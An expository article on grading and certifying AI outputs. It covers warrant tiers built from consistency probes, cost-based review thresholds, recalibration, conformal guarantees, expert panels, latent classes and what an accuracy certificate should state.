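A model can give a reasonable recommendation and still get a low tier. If the two devices are about equally good, switching between them is reasonable. "Laptop" may be the best single answer for college students in general even though illustrators need something else. A user learns more from seeing that exception than from the word "conditional", and Vardi and Sedoc suggest showing users the probes that caused reversals.

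They also say that a T3 reversal weakens only the extension of the recommendation to other people, not the original recommendation. Someone who asked about college students therefore has no reason to prefer Strong to Basic Warrant. Strong Warrant matters to a shop that wants to give all its customers the same advice.

### Do the tiers match expert and public opinion?

Vardi and Sedoc took 22 topics from two public collections of chatbot conversations and wrote 100 questions about them, each with two options. They tested seven models on these questions.

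They first checked whether the probes changed the questions as intended. Eighteen people compared 24 probes with the original questions, and a majority chose the intended relationship for 23 of them. Individual ratings matched it 97.9% of the time for T2, 78.5% for T1 and 72.2% for T3, where two of the five possible answers counted as correct. The T1 figure is the most worrying, because if rewording a question accidentally changes the decision, a sound recommendation can be graded No Warrant.

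A second check used 40 new questions in ten sets of four, and each set had one question meant for each tier. Subject experts wrote half the sets and reviewed the others. Average tiers followed the intended order in all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant in five. The exception, GPT-4.1 nano, gave No Warrant to 36 of the 40 questions.

Exact matches were less common. GPT-5.6 Sol's tier matched the intended one for 60% of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano's for 30%, compared with 25% for random matching. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Strong Warrant to all ten questions meant for that tier, but Claude Haiku 4.5's average for the same ten was 1.7, on a scale where Basic is 2 and Strong is 3. So the certificate is better at ordering groups of questions than at placing a single recommendation in the right tier.

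For the third check, Vardi and Sedoc asked 62 people to choose between the same options in the original 100 questions, with about 21 people answering each question. If $n_1$ people chose one option and $n_2$ the other, the consensus was

$$c = \frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{n_1 + n_2},$$

so a split of 14 to 7 gives 0.33. Higher tiers went with greater consensus in all seven models, significantly so in six. The rank correlations ranged from 0.145 for Llama 3.1 8B, the exception, to 0.585 for Llama 3.3 70B.

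The models also stated their confidence in each recommendation, from 0 to 100. The last three columns of the table show how much of the variation in consensus, measured on ranks, each predictor explains. The warrant column contains the squares of the reported correlations.

| Model | No Warrant | Strong Warrant | Warrant alone | Confidence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 26 | 31% | 24% | 34% |
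| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 9 | 14% | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 27 | 27% | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 36 | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 15 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 32 | 34% | 16% | 35% |

Confidence did better than warrant for two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it takes one extra question instead of about 30. Adding warrant to confidence raised the share by about four percentage points for Sonnet and three for Sol, though the gain for Sol could be due to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, adding warrant more than doubled the share.

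The two measures can give very different results for the same recommendation. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence in their choice, but both failed T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident when choosing whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test.

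Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that human consensus is a limited check because people can agree on a mistake. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may give stable answers wherever people tend to agree, whether or not those answers are good. Consensus also doesn't test the whole scale. The participants saw only the original questions, so their agreement provides little evidence about whether advice extends to a broader group. Adding T1 to T0 significantly improved the prediction of consensus for six models, and adding T2 did so for four, but adding T3 did so for none. The evidence for the distinction between Basic and Strong therefore comes mainly from the 40 questions with intended tiers.

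The link with consensus may also exist because some choices are easier for both people and models. Vardi and Sedoc controlled for how long people took to answer, and this weakened the relationship by only 3.5% to 12.4%. But response time was only weakly related to consensus, so it was probably a poor measure of how close the two options were, and controlling for it does little to rule out this explanation.

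### One reversal decides the tier

If a recommendation reverses in a share $h$ of the narrower contexts that matter, and the probes are a random sample of those contexts, its chance of passing T2 with $n$ probes is $(1-h)^n$. With $h = 10\%$, it passes eight probes 43% of the time and 20 probes 12% of the time. The rule can also be too strict. If each of 30 probes has an independent 2% chance of a reversal, the recommendation misses Strong Warrant about 45% of the time.

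Certificates with different numbers of probes are therefore not comparable, and a company could raise its tiers by asking fewer or easier questions. Vardi and Sedoc let organisations choose how many probes to use. They describe the pass-or-fail rule as a design choice and keep the reversal counts so that others can apply a graded one. Their results favour a graded rule. For six of the seven models, a score that kept the order of the tests but also used the reversal rates had a higher correlation with consensus than the four tiers did.

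The choice of probes also matters. When Vardi and Sedoc had GPT-5.4 mini write a new set under revised instructions, the correlation with consensus stayed significant but fell for all five models with results from both sets. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it dropped from 0.557 to 0.384.

T2 is supposed to use "plausible" narrower contexts, but there is no definition of "plausible". College students who already own a laptop are a real group, and a tablet is the obvious recommendation for them. With enough contexts like this, almost any advice becomes conditional. Vardi and Sedoc used every T2 probe that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, so in effect any context it generated counted as plausible.

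They answer that no certificate can cover every context, so a tier always depends on the probes behind it. An organisation could choose contexts it knows are common among its customers, or let users add their own. This is sensible advice for one organisation, but two organisations could then honestly give the same recommendation different tiers. Weighting each context by the number of people in it might help, because an exception for illustration students would then count for less than one for all business students.

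### Consistent answers can be wrong

A hiring model that always favoured men could earn Strong Warrant for a biased recommendation. A program that favoured laptops over tablets for everybody could earn it too, as long as it could distinguish "better" from "worse". Vardi and Sedoc accept this, saying that a certificate describes the support a model shows, not where that support comes from, and presupposes a suitable model. But this leaves a difficult part of the assessment to somebody else. One partial safeguard would be to include probes where the recommendation should change, such as one about a course that requires drawing on a screen.

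Questions with known answers show how large the problem can be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 replies to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 replies per model per question. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be correct, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its replies, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

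Some of the apparent value of consistency comes from easy questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of AI agents on the same tasks. The agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they acted consistently and 41% to 65% where they did not. But on the hardest tasks, 52 of 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong, although not all of these were real errors.

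Larger models may not solve this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector based on variation in meaning had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54, roughly chance or worse, for the repeated ones.

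### Simpler tests of consistency

T0 is ordinary repeated sampling. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the T0 reversal rate had almost no relation to human consensus, with correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. The T1 rate correlated more strongly, at 0.455 and 0.304. Rewording also affects answers on ordinary benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of multiple-choice questions across the original wording and five paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that accuracy stays fairly stable while individual answers change, so a model's total score can hide these changes.

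A model that reverses its recommendation when the options swap places may be indifferent between them, or it may have a habit of favoring or avoiding certain positions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models forced to choose use the order of the options to express indifference, for instance by always picking the first. Averaging over both orders better predicted the models' other choices. On Ding's science questions, GPT-4.1 and its mini version both picked option D too rarely regardless of its content, which looks more like a habit. No Warrant is a reasonable label in both cases, since neither indifference nor habit gives the user a reason to prefer one option.

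T1 also resembles metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester checks a relation between outputs. For example, squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result, even if the tester cannot calculate that result. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes a study of about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations. On average, 18% of the tests failed. But when the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults, partly because a paraphrase can change the meaning of a question. The study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), calls false alarms a major challenge. If T1 had a similar rate of false alarms, a rule that fails a recommendation after one reversal would often be wrong.

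Metamorphic testing normally treats a broken relation as a fault. The certificate's main advance is to treat a reversal in a new context as information about where the advice applies. A company could get much of this benefit without tiers by running the T2 probes and listing the exceptions.

Forecasting offers a better test of consistency because the outcome eventually becomes known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, someone could bet against it and be sure of a profit, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues preferred this to a pass-or-fail rule because a forecaster that gives 48% once and 50% the next time is not useless.

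More consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. This comparison was between forecasters, so it does not show that a model's most consistent predictions are its most accurate. Making a forecaster more consistent did not improve its accuracy, but a newer method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) did, lowering the Brier score by about 9%. Vardi and Sedoc suggest studying certificates in settings where outcomes later become known. A choice between two products could be such a setting if the question were which would sell more.

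They also suggest adding agreement between models as evidence, as long as the models aren't just repeating the same error. Models often do repeat each other's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

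Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. The format probably explains part of the difference, because their questions were open-ended, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. A choice between a laptop and a tablet has just two possible answers, so two models choosing at random would agree half the time.

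## Where to draw the lines between tiers

A cut score is the value at which one tier ends and the next begins. Evaluators can set cut scores in four main ways, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Source of the line | What the evaluator needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of acting | the cost of an error and of each kind of check | the probabilities are accurate |
| Labelled data | past outputs with known results | new outputs resemble the past ones |
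| Expert panel | people who know the work well | experts can picture a barely acceptable performance |
| Latent structure | several marks for each output | the outputs fall into separate groups |

### Lines from the costs of acting

Suppose that a company can use an AI system's answer as it stands, give it a light check, or review it in full. An undetected error costs 100. A light check costs 1 and catches 60% of errors, while a full review costs 5 and catches all of them. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected costs are

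$$\text{no review: } 100(1-p), \qquad \text{light check: } 1 + 40(1-p), \qquad \text{full review: } 5.$$

Using the answer without review is cheaper than a light check if $60(1-p) < 1$, which means $p$ is above about 98.3%. A light check is cheaper than a full review if $40(1-p) < 4$, which means $p$ is above 90%. The company therefore has three tiers, with lines at 90% and 98.3%.

If an undetected error costs 1,000 instead, the lines move to 99% and about 99.83%. The table shows the expected cost of each action at four probabilities.

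| Probability of being correct | No review, error costs 100 | Light check, error costs 100 | No review, error costs 1,000 | Light check, error costs 1,000 | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.04 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 3 | 50 | 21 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 9 | 200 | 81 | 5 |

An answer that is 95% likely to be correct needs only a light check if an error would do little harm, but a full review if an error would do serious harm. Reviewers therefore can't decide how to treat an answer from a label such as "high confidence" unless they also know how much harm an error would do.

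More generally, let an error cost $L$, a light check cost $a$ and catch a share $k$ of errors, and a full review cost $b$. The two lines are at error probabilities of

$$\frac{a}{kL} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{b-a}{(1-k)L}.$$

If errors cost ten times as much, both lines move ten times closer to certainty. The middle tier exists only if $a < kb$, so in this example the light check has to catch more than 20% of errors to be worth having, whatever an error costs. The number of actions also limits the number of useful tiers. A fourth tier wouldn't help this company, because it has only three ways to treat an answer.

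Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

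The example assumes that a full review never fails. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption in its rule for choosing whether to accept or review a value. If an error costs $L$, and a review costs $c$ and leaves an error with probability $r$, then review is worthwhile when the value's probability of being correct is below $1 - r - c/L$. With a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, the threshold is 95% for a perfect reviewer and 93% for one who leaves 2% of reviewed values wrong.

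Reviewers may also do worse on the answers that most need review. *UCCI* (2026) covers the related choice of when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. It proves that a single line minimises cost if the larger model's accuracy doesn't depend on which questions it receives, and calls this its most restrictive assumption. The assumption is doubtful for people too, since a question that confuses a model may also confuse a reviewer. If the light check caught only 30% of errors on doubtful answers, the line between a light check and a full review would rise from 90% to 94.3%.

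Inaccurate probabilities can do more damage than imperfect reviewers. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated probabilities averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. A company that trusted the 98% figure would give such an answer a light check, at an actual expected cost of 8.2, when a full review would cost 5.

### Correcting probabilities with labelled data

Recalibration replaces a model's stated probabilities with ones that match how often its past answers were correct. In the simplest method, histogram binning, the evaluator sorts labelled answers into bins by stated probability, then gives each new answer a probability equal to the share of labelled answers in its bin that were correct.

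Isotonic regression also requires that a higher score never mean a lower chance of being correct. When neighbouring bins break this rule, the method merges them and uses their average, repeating this until the values never fall. In the invented example below, each bin has 100 answers.

| Stated probability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 50% | 66% | 62% | 85% | 95% |
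| Isotonic regression | 50% | 64% | 64% | 85% | 95% |

With the company's original lines at 90% and 98.3%, answers stated with 100% confidence would get a light check, all others would get a full review, and none would qualify for use without review. The 95% accuracy of the answers stated with 100% confidence is also uncertain, because five errors in 100 answers are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 89% to 98%, a range that includes the 90% line.

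Adding labels reduces calibration error, but slowly. According to *UCCI*, the expected calibration error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ or faster under standard conditions, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many labels. In practice, a modest number can be enough to make a threshold useful. Moon recalibrated the final OLMo 3 model's assessments of its own answers and withheld answers whose recalibrated assessment fell below 0.75. With 100 labels this scored −0.042, worse than abstaining on every question, which scores 0. With 200 labels it scored +0.023, and with 2,540 only +0.036.

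### What conformal methods guarantee

Recalibration gives an estimate with no guarantee of how far off it may be. Conformal methods set the lines between tiers so that a stated error rate holds on average, even if the model's probabilities are poor. They require exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the past and new examples is equally likely. Random draws from the same pool meet this condition.

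For example, on a multiple-choice test with a target of 90%, the evaluator runs the model on 99 questions with known answers. For each question, the evaluator records a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, then finds the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the model answers each new question with every option to which it gives a probability of at least 15%.

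The proof needs only counting. If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct option. For $n$ past examples and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the evaluator takes the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the guarantee as

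$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the correct answer}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

(Papers on the subject call this probability coverage, which is a different quantity from the share of questions that a model answers.)

If an evaluator builds tiers from the size of the set, with single-option sets at the top, the 90% guarantee may not hold within each tier because it is an average over all questions. For example, if half of the sets have one option and contain the correct answer 84% of the time, and the larger sets contain it 96% of the time, the average is 90% but the top tier falls short. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct.

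Conformal methods for abstention raise a similar problem. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses one to limit the chance that a model gives a wrong answer, over all questions, including those it abstains on. As the paper notes, a model that always abstains stays within the limit. Terven and colleagues distinguish this rate from the error rate among the answers a user sees. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets 40% of those wrong has an error rate of only 8% over all questions.

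A tier's label should usually describe the error rate within the tier, which is harder to control. With a limit of 10%, every wrong answer in the tier needs nine right ones to offset it, so the tier can meet the limit, exceed it and meet it again as the evaluator lowers the bar for entry. Choosing the lowest bar that meets the limit favours bars that met it by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which an earlier method that chose the bar this way exceeds its limit.

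Their remedy starts from a strict threshold that meets the limit by a clear margin on separate data, then searches only slightly below it. On three question sets, this accepted more answers than the strict threshold alone, though little could be certified where the margin was small. The resulting rate is an average over possible calibration samples, so a company with an unlucky sample could still exceed the limit.

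Some limits are out of reach however the evaluator chooses the line. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of all answers wrong and the evaluator allows an error rate of $\alpha$ among those released, the best possible filter withholds only wrong answers. Even then, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that it must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

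Kotte found an average error rate of 80.4% on NQ-Open for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A tier with at most 10% errors would have to exclude at least 78.2% of their answers. At strict error limits, the most successful of the three procedures Kotte tried certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit.

For long answers, the usual method scores each claim for risk and deletes those above a threshold. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits Mohri and Hashimoto with a version that guarantees a probability that all the remaining claims are factual. As with every method in this family, the guarantee covers agreement with the labels used to set the threshold. If the fact-checker that supplied those labels accepts a common myth, the filter can certify the myth too.

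### Lines that fail on new data

A line can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, aiming for answer sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The tests varied the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and the precision with which the computer stored the model's numbers. When these settings were the same for calibration and use, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time. When they differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%.

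Changing the temperature can move an option across a fixed probability line without changing how the model ranks the options. If a model gives two options 70% and 30%, halving the temperature changes these to about 84% and 16%, so a line at 20% would no longer keep the second option. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold, which restores the guarantee for those settings but can make the sets larger. The size of the problem varied between models and datasets, and some mismatched settings made the sets too cautious.

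New questions can cause the same failure. When the labels came from the test questions themselves, Moon's threshold on recalibrated assessments clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at $t = 0.5$ and about matched it at $t = 0.75$. Moon then calibrated the threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At $t = 0.75$, the threshold let through answers to 29% of the questions and scored 0.071 lower than the "I abstain" instruction, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.75. It also scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

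Declining almost everything, as the models did under that instruction, is hard to beat at a high threshold when most answers are doubtful. In the other direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict, but it still beat the instruction by 0.104 at $t = 0.5$. Transferring a threshold from harder to easier questions may therefore discard good answers without letting through many bad ones.

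Terven and colleagues' results show how much a tier's error rate can change between datasets. They calibrated Qwen3-14B's assessments on TriviaQA and released answers that scored above 65%, so fewer than 35% of the released answers should have been wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, 23.0% were wrong, but on NQ-Open, with the same model and threshold, 63.2% were. Error rates were lower with their separately trained judge of answers, but still rose from 16.2% to 45.7%.

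Conformal guarantees don't hold when a threshold is moved to a different dataset, because the new questions are not exchangeable with the old ones. Kotte tested 16 such moves in which the model's overall error rate was above the limit, and the threshold failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better. A monitor that released answers only when it had enough evidence correctly certified none of the 16. Anyone who adopts a threshold set on other data should first label a sample of their own outputs.

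### Asking a panel

Professional exams often have no obvious cost or later outcome from which to derive a pass mark, so experts set it by judgement. The most common procedure comes from a footnote that William Angoff published in 1971. In the version described in *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), each judge imagines 100 candidates who are only just competent and estimates how many would answer each question correctly. If a judge's estimates for a four-question test are 90, 70, 60 and 40, that judge's pass mark is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. The panel's pass mark is the average of the judges' pass marks. To add a higher tier, the judges repeat the exercise with candidates who are only just excellent.

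Modified versions let judges discuss and revise their estimates, or show them how real candidates performed. Both changes tend to bring judges' estimates closer together, but Ricker warns that the agreement may no longer reflect what the judges expect. The panels for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) receive real performance data, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (2024). Their recommendation isn't final, and USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024) lists the other evidence its committee considered, including surveys of medical schools and licensing officials, trends in candidates' results, and the precision of the scores.

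Judges can disagree widely about where to set a pass mark. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) reports the pass marks that ten teachers set for a 120-question exam at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. The teachers had two hours of training but did not discuss the questions. Their pass marks ranged from 59% to 81% and averaged 69.1%. The panel's reliability coefficient, which would be 1 for perfectly consistent estimates, was 0.74. The researchers projected that it would be 0.53 with four judges and 0.85 with 20.

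They also gave the task to five language models, whose pass marks ranged from 66% to 72% and averaged 68.9%. Under either panel's pass mark, 52 of the 73 students would have passed. The models' estimates also correlated somewhat better with the questions' real difficulty than the teachers' did (0.55 against 0.44). This is decent evidence that models could do some of a panel's work, but weaker evidence that 69% is the right pass mark. Models that learned from similar texts may agree for that reason alone, and the results come from only one exam.

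To set a line for AI outputs, a panel could estimate how often a barely acceptable reply would meet each criterion in a medical rubric. But such a reply is hard to picture. Teachers meet borderline students every year, and those students mostly fail on the hard questions. A language model can solve a hard problem and then miss an easy one, so experience with people is a poor guide to what a borderline model gets right. Judges could instead read real outputs of different quality and mark the ones that are just good enough.

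Lines set by a panel can also outlast the tests they were made for. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, has three tiers, Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) found considerable disagreement among the panelists who set the lines in 1992, and rounds of discussion did not always reduce it. Officials rewrote the tier descriptions after the lines were set, so the published descriptions were not the ones the panelists had used.

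The test's content changed over the next 24 years, but most of the lines stayed the same, and the evaluation warned that their meaning may have changed. In 1994 Congress ordered that the tiers carry a "trial" label until an evaluation found them reasonable and valid, and the label was still in place 22 years later. Keeping the lines fixed preserved a long record of trends, however. Developers of AI benchmarks must choose more often between keeping lines and redrawing them, because they replace questions within months when the questions become too easy for models.

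### Looking for natural groups

If outputs came in distinct kinds, an evaluator could put the lines in the gaps. Latent class analysis looks for such kinds in a set of categorical marks, such as passes and fails on several criteria. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) describes the model. Each output belongs to one of $K$ hidden classes, class $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the outputs, and each class has its own chance of every mark. The probability of a set of marks $x_1, \dots, x_J$ is

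$$P(x_1, \dots, x_J) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(x_j \mid k).$$

The product assumes local independence, meaning that marks are unrelated within a class. Software finds the shares and chances that make the observed marks most likely, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an output belongs to each class.

Suppose 70% of replies are sound and pass each of three criteria 90% of the time, while the other 30% are flawed and pass each criterion 30% of the time.

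| Criteria passed | Probability that the reply is sound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 0.7% |

The natural line is between replies with one pass and replies with two. But a quarter of the replies with two passes are flawed, so an evaluator might still want a middle tier for them, even though there are only two classes.

The analyst usually chooses $K$ by fitting models with one class, two classes and so on, and comparing them on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) used two such measures, the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria, to settle on four kinds of learner. The number of marks limits how large $K$ can be. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) had five yes-or-no marks, which can form 32 patterns and so provide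 31 independent proportions. Six classes would need 35 parameters, more than the data can determine. Five classes would need 29, leaving only two degrees of freedom to test the model.

A latent class model can fit well even when the classes don't exist. If quality varies smoothly, replies near the top pass most criteria and replies near the bottom fail most, and the model will sort these into a "good" class and a "bad" class. With enough data it will add classes in between, because each one approximates another slice of the continuum. *Degree-heterogeneous Latent Class Analysis for High-dimensional Discrete Data* (2024) criticises most existing methods for ignoring differences of degree within a class and proposes a model that allows for both classes and differences of degree within them.

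A fairer test is to fit a continuous model, such as a version of the graded response model, to the same marks and compare how well it and the class model predict marks not used to fit either. The analyst can also simulate data from the fitted continuous model and count how many classes the software finds. If it finds three in these data, which have none, then finding three in the real data is weak evidence of distinct classes. Classes that differ only in being better or worse on every criterion suggest a continuum, whereas a class that is accurate but unsafe alongside one that is safe but inaccurate suggests different kinds of reply.

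Gaps between groups of scores can also come from the grader. The three groups in GPT-4's marks on ELITR-Bench may reflect how GPT-4 used the scale more than any gap in the quality of the answers. Even when the groups reflect real differences in quality, the evaluator still needs to weigh the consequences of errors or consult a panel to decide which groups are good enough to use.

### What a line throws away

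Most evidence about AI outputs is a matter of degree, and dividing it into tiers loses information. If the lines are at 90% and 98.3% probability of being correct, answers at 90.1% and 98.2% get the same label, while answers at 89.9% and 90.1% get different ones. This doesn't harm the company that chose the lines, because the three tiers match its three possible actions. But a second company, for which an error costs 1,000, needs lines at 99% and 99.83%. Both are inside the first company's top tier, so the second company can't use the labels to decide which top-tier answers to check. Publishing each answer's probability beside its tier avoids this problem.

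In 1957 the statistician David Cox calculated how much of the variation in scores is preserved when they are grouped into tiers. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the lines are placed to preserve as much as possible, two tiers preserve 64% of the variation, three 81%, four 88% and five 92%. Further tiers add little, and only if the scores are accurate.

Measurement error matters most near a line. In the exam that Kassab and colleagues studied, scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a reliability of 0.91, which implies a standard error of $15\sqrt{1-0.91} = 4.5$ points. If errors are normally distributed, a student whose true level is 2 points above the line scores below it about 33% of the time, compared with about 2% for a student 9 points above.

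Kassab and colleagues lowered the pass mark by one standard error, as some exam boards do. A student whose true score is exactly at the panel's original mark then fails 16% of the time instead of 50%, but one whose true score is 4.5 points lower passes half the time. Lowering the mark protects students from unfair failure. For a tier of AI outputs that people will use without review, wrongly admitting an output is usually the worse mistake, which is a reason to raise the line instead.

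Ricker suggests leaving a "region of indecision" one standard error wide between tiers and retesting anyone who falls into it, though she doubts this is often feasible for exams. Rechecking is much easier for AI outputs, since a second grader can mark the borderline ones.

Grading error also limits how many tiers are worth having. Suppose the true quality of outputs is spread evenly across a middle tier of width $w$. If every mark is off by $e$, and $e$ is smaller than $w$, a share $e/w$ of these outputs is put in the wrong tier. If the marks are off by $m$ on average, the share is about $m/w$, or somewhat less if some errors are larger than $w$.

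With a single rubric, the judges that Dev and colleagues tested were off by an average of 5.8% of the scale on DNA-ordering tasks and 12.9% on school essays. With three equal tiers, they would misplace about 17% of middle-tier answers on the DNA tasks and 39% of middle-tier essays. With five tiers, those error rates could reach 29% and 65%. Three tiers might be acceptable for the DNA tasks, but even three would be too many for the essays for most purposes.

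A tier also needs enough outputs for somebody to check its error rate. When Terven and colleagues set their recalibrated threshold at 85%, only two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers passed. Both were correct, but two answers are far too few to show that the tier's label is accurate.

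## What a certificate based on tiers can assert

A certificate is a documented statement that a system or its outputs meet a stated standard. A developer who certifies the top tier of a system's outputs has usually checked only a sample, so the certificate can state an upper limit on the tier's error rate only for one kind of task and one version of the model. Many existing "levels" rank something else, such as how much harm a failure would do or how thoroughly an auditor looked. From December 2027, European law will require developers of some AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but it does not specify which measure to use.

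### Three things a level can rank

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that answers questions about drug doses. The answers in its top tier are right 99% of the time, a wrong dose could kill a patient, and the only test was one the developer ran on 50 questions. The system could be "level 3" for the reliability of its outputs, "level 4" for the stakes and "level 1" for confidence in the assessment. If the certificate gives only a number, the hospital has to guess which of the three it means.

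IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protective device may fail. Engineers determine the level by working out how dangerous a hazard is, such as pressure building up in a chemical tank, and how much the device must reduce the risk. If the device has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 allows it to fail up to one in 10 times it is needed, SIL 2 one in 100, SIL 3 one in 1,000 and SIL 4 one in 10,000. The reliability target therefore depends on the potential harm, so a fairly harmless tank needs only SIL 1 even if its valve is excellent.

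The ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence was drafting a series of specifications on functional safety and AI systems in mid-2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, rates confidence in the assessment on seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. EAL1 requires little more than testing the product's functions, EAL4 adds a methodical review of its design, and EAL7 requires formal verification of the design. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it is more secure. A separate document lists the security functions they examine, so a product that protects against very little can reach a higher level than one that protects against a lot. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002, and Microsoft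 kept issuing security patches for it until 2010.

### What the certificate has to contain

A buyer needs at least six pieces of information to use a certified tier. The entries below describe an invented system that reads the amount due from invoices.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of tasks | English-language invoices from the company's suppliers, January to June 2026 |
| Model version | version 4.2, with the prompt and settings listed in an appendix |
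| Tier rule | top tier: recalibrated probability of at least 98.3% |
| Error rate | no errors in 179 randomly chosen top-tier outputs, so below 1.67% with 95% confidence |
| Coverage | 40% of outputs are in the top tier |
| Expiry | on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the model, prompt, settings or mix of invoices changes |

A certificate should name the population of questions it covers because the same threshold can work on one set of questions and fail on another, as Terven and colleagues found. It should also list the settings with the model version because a change in temperature or numerical precision can be enough to invalidate a tier's guarantee.

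A certificate that gives an error rate for the top tier also needs to give coverage, the share of invoices that reach that tier. Otherwise, a developer can lower the error rate by raising the bar until only the simplest invoices qualify, even though the system then saves its users less work. The certificate also needs to define an error. A system that gives the right amount in the wrong currency has made a serious mistake, but a program that compares only the digits would mark the answer correct.

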